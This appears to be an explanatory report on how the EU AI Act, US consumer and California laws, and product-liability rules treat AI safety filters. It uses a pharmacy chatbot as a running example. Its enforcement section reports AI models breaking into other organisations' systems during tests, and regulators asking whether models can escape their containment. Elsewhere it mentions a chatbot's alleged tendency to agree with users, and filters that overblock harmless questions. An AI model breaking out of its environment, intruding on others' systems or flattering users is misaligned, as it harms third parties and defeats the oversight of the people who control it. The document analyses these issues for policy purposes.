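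### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the article, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They should also be able to override a decision or stop the system.

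If a reviewer approves 400 of the hiring assistant's decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets an average of 72 seconds. The log will record 400 human approvals whether or not the reviewer thought about any of them. To test the review, the employer could plant 50 wrong rejections among a month's cases. If the reviewer overturned only ten, the employer would know that the review catches about a fifth of such errors.

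Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Providers have to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, which they might do with a page in the manual. But the deployer, as the reviewer's employer, decides how many cases the reviewer gets each day.

Amer and colleagues argue that responsible oversight requires more than an approval step. The reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what the system does. Without these, she may take the blame for failures she had no real chance of preventing.

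### Accuracy and resistance to attack

A filter's test results are most directly useful under the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand errors and attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail.

Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of a filter when harmful exchanges are rare. Only 10 of the pharmacy's 100,000 daily exchanges are harmful, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time, and its provider could truthfully print that figure in the instructions. A buyer would learn more from the share of harmful exchanges caught, the share of harmless ones blocked, and the results of tests by skilled attackers.

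Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum score. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Even a very accurate filter would not show whether a hiring assistant chooses applicants well, because the filter is only one part of the system.

### The most capable models

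Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It binds the company that supplies the pharmacy's model, not the pharmacy. INNOQ's *Article 55* summarizes it as four duties: the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its equipment from intruders.

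Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter lists input and output filtering as one of several possible safeguards. It also commits companies to set criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, to explain in a report why a model meets those criteria, and to report serious incidents by set deadlines. A company can discover an incident from its filter logs, but to estimate how much harm the model could do if the filter failed, it has to test the model with the filter off.

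### The Commission's first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how providers must give evaluators access to a model.

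The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They could therefore check whether a filter produced flags and whether anyone read them. National authorities would normally supervise a company like the pharmacy, which builds on someone else's model.

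The first cases concern the summer's security tests, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to leading providers cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

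*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research.

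The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, examines the closely related question of whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo, who works for the AI evaluator Apollo Research, identifies four readings of the Act that would cover such models, sets out the objections based on the research exemptions, and suggests that the provisions can be read together. The answer may depend on whether the tested models were already on sale and whether a test that reaches other companies' computers still counts as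 laboratory research, and filter logs would not settle either point.

### A ban that mentions filters

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits selling any system intended to create non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits selling a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it.

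The recitals list measures that could count as safeguards, including prompt guardrails, content filters, refusal training and ways to report abuse. These are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also respond when people report misuse.

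A provider would therefore need test results and a record of corrections in addition to the filter. Breaking one of the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Consumer protection and California's laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its older power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

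Although a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, the documents it lists suggest what a company might need to defend itself. If the pharmacy advertised that its assistant "blocks unsafe advice", proof that it had a filter would not show that the claim was true. The pharmacy would need test results and complaint records that supported the claim at the time customers read it.

California has passed more specific laws, two of which took effect in January 2026. One of them, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which offer humanlike social interaction. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably would not apply to the pharmacy's assistant. An operator must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that could encourage suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must also remind users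 it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue.

A filter can recognise a suicidal message and trigger the referral, but the operator still has to decide what happens if the user ignores the referral.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

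Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a published promise can become a legal duty. If a developer promised in its framework to filter every route to a model, one unfiltered route could be a violation. The developer would need records showing that it had checked every route.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

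An auditor could check much that a company cannot prove by having a filter, such as whether staff can stop a release. The audit's value will depend on what the company lets the auditor see, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

### Design defect and failure to warn

Courts usually become involved after someone has been hurt. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. The *First Amended Complaint* brings each claim under both strict liability and negligence.

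Under strict liability, the Raines do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. To prove negligence, the Raines must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

The complaint mainly blames ChatGPT's design rather than a missing filter, citing its memory for personal details, humanlike manner, and tendency to agree with users and keep conversations going. It also alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". If a jury accepts that these choices made the product dangerous, a better output filter would address only part of the claim.

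The failure-to-warn claim concerns what OpenAI told people about risks it knew of or could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That is relevant to whether the company took care, but telling a user to seek help is different from warning him or his parents that long conversations with the product might make a crisis worse.

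Strict product liability applies only to products, and the parties in the coordinated California cases dispute whether ChatGPT is one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or private data. Financial loss alone does not count, so a passenger in Jake Moffatt's position could not use the directive to recover an air fare.

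Two rules in the directive make a company's safety records more important. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a claimant in an injury case may use a provider's failure to do its risk analysis against it.

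For a product whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. A company that sells safety filters might face this argument when a filter fails. It is less certain how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot, because under the directive's recitals, information itself is not a product.

### Whether a filter helps the defendant

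A filter's records can help either side in court. A company that tested its filter, acted on the flags and fixed the problems they revealed has good evidence of reasonable care. If the company did not act on the flags, a plaintiff can use the same records to show that it had notice of the danger. The Raines make this argument when they say that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" their son's decline.

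A filter is also evidence of what a company could technically have done. If ChatGPT could refuse requests for copyrighted text, as the complaint alleges, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that ChatGPT could not have interrupted a conversation about suicide. The company could still argue that interrupting would have left the user worse off.

A company would gain little by going without filters to avoid learning about problems. It can be liable for failing to warn of risks it could have discovered, and a jury may find it negligent not to look. The European directive does offer a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit it. A company with a self-harm filter could hardly claim that the danger was undiscoverable, but neither could a company without one if research on the danger had been published.

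US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs. California, however, has allowed such evidence in strict-liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). In such a case, a plaintiff may present a filter added after the injury as evidence that the company could have made its product safer earlier.

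### What each kind of evidence can show

| Duty or claim | Filter logs | Hazard analysis | Test results | Incident records | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | How often one safeguard acted | Which risks the provider found, and why it chose each safeguard | Whether the remaining risk is within the provider's limits | Risks that the analysis missed | Whether people can do what the plan expects |
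| Human oversight (Article 14) | When a reviewer received a flag | Which decisions need a person | How many planted errors reviewers catch | Interventions that came too late | Staffing, training and power to stop the system |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Flags, but not misses | Which errors matter most | Error rates and resistance to attack | Failures that the tests did not cover | Whether staff correct errors |
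| Most capable models (Article 55) | Misuse that the filter noticed | How the model could cause large-scale harm | What the model can do with and without safeguards | Serious incidents and the response | Who can halt a test or release |
| Companion chatbots (SB 243) | Referrals to crisis services | How a conversation could worsen a crisis | Suicidal messages that the filter misses | What happened after referrals | Who follows up |
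| Design defect | What the company could detect | Safer designs it considered | Whether a safer design worked | Earlier injuries and complaints | Whether anyone acted on flags |
| Failure to warn | What the company had noticed | Risks it foresaw | Limits it had measured | When it learned of the danger | Who decided what to tell users |

The pharmacy's hazard analysis would help it choose safeguards and later explain that choice to a court. The analysis could also hurt the pharmacy if it listed a serious danger that nobody dealt with.

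### Rules that state how much error they allow

Some rules prohibit a system from ever producing a certain kind of content. When a filter cannot enforce such a rule exactly, Amer and colleagues think the rule should specify how much error is acceptable, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes.

A rule for the pharmacy might read:

- In ordinary use, no more than one dosing reply in 1,000 may exceed the safe limit for the customer.
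- A skilled tester with an ordinary account and 40 hours to spend should not find a reusable way to obtain such replies.
- A pharmacist must review every known error within a day.

An inspector could check the first part with a random sample. If the true error rate is $r$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ replies is

$$(1-r)^n$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, an inspector would have to read 2,995 replies to bring the chance of finding no errors below 5 percent. A sample of that size with no errors would be good evidence that the pharmacy was within the limit, but reading it would take about 150 hours at three minutes a reply. A pharmacy with half the permitted error rate would produce an error-free sample only 22 percent of the time, so a fairer test would use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

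Amer and colleagues also want companies to separate what they have proved from what they have measured, and to describe what their filters wrongly block. A rule that limited only dangerous replies would encourage the pharmacy to block nearly every question about doses, so the rule should also limit wrongful blocking.

### The case for absolute duties

Tolerating an error rate means accepting some harm. If the assistant gives 1,000 dosing replies a day, a limit of one error in 1,000 allows about 365 dangerous replies a year. If someone died after one of those replies, their family would be right to consider the limit a poor excuse.

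Strict liability lets such families claim compensation without requiring perfection in advance. The company pays for the harm a defect causes, however rare, so it has a reason to keep improving after meeting the official limit. A company that only has to meet a target can stop there, or choose an easy test. Article 9 has this weakness because providers set their own thresholds.

Some absolute rules are also achievable. For example, the refund service can block any second refund for the same order, so an error allowance would only give the pharmacy an excuse not to build the check.

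A tolerated failure rate therefore suits rules about what text means, while an absolute duty suits rules about actions that software can check. Courts can still hold a company strictly liable for injuries under either approach. The new European ban already combines the two. It prohibits systems intended for abuse outright and judges other systems by whether they have reasonable safeguards.

### When compliance favours the visible safeguard

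A filter is easy to show an inspector because it has a dashboard, a version number and a long list of what it blocked. A pharmacy that instead removes the refund tool from the assistant that reads its e-mail may prevent more harm, but it will have almost nothing to count for the inspector.

Some compliance measures reward visible interventions. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the count will not show whether anyone received help. If the law had applied in 2025 and OpenAI's account is right, Adam Raine's conversations alone could have added more than 100 referrals to the company's total.

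*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks on whether a provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness reports. A provider could answer yes to both even if its filter missed half of all harmful content. The law is stricter than the checklist because it also requires the system's accuracy to be appropriate.

Germany's 2017 law on illegal online content is a precedent for rules that push companies towards automated filtering. That precedent does not prove that AI companies have neglected better designs to satisfy regulators. Burt and colleagues attribute product teams' reliance on filters mainly to time pressure and convenience.

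Article 9 encourages the opposite by putting design first, as do the Commission's questions about containment. An inspector could reinforce this by asking the pharmacy to list the hazards it has removed as well as those it filters. The record would then show that the pharmacy removed the refund tool, and why.
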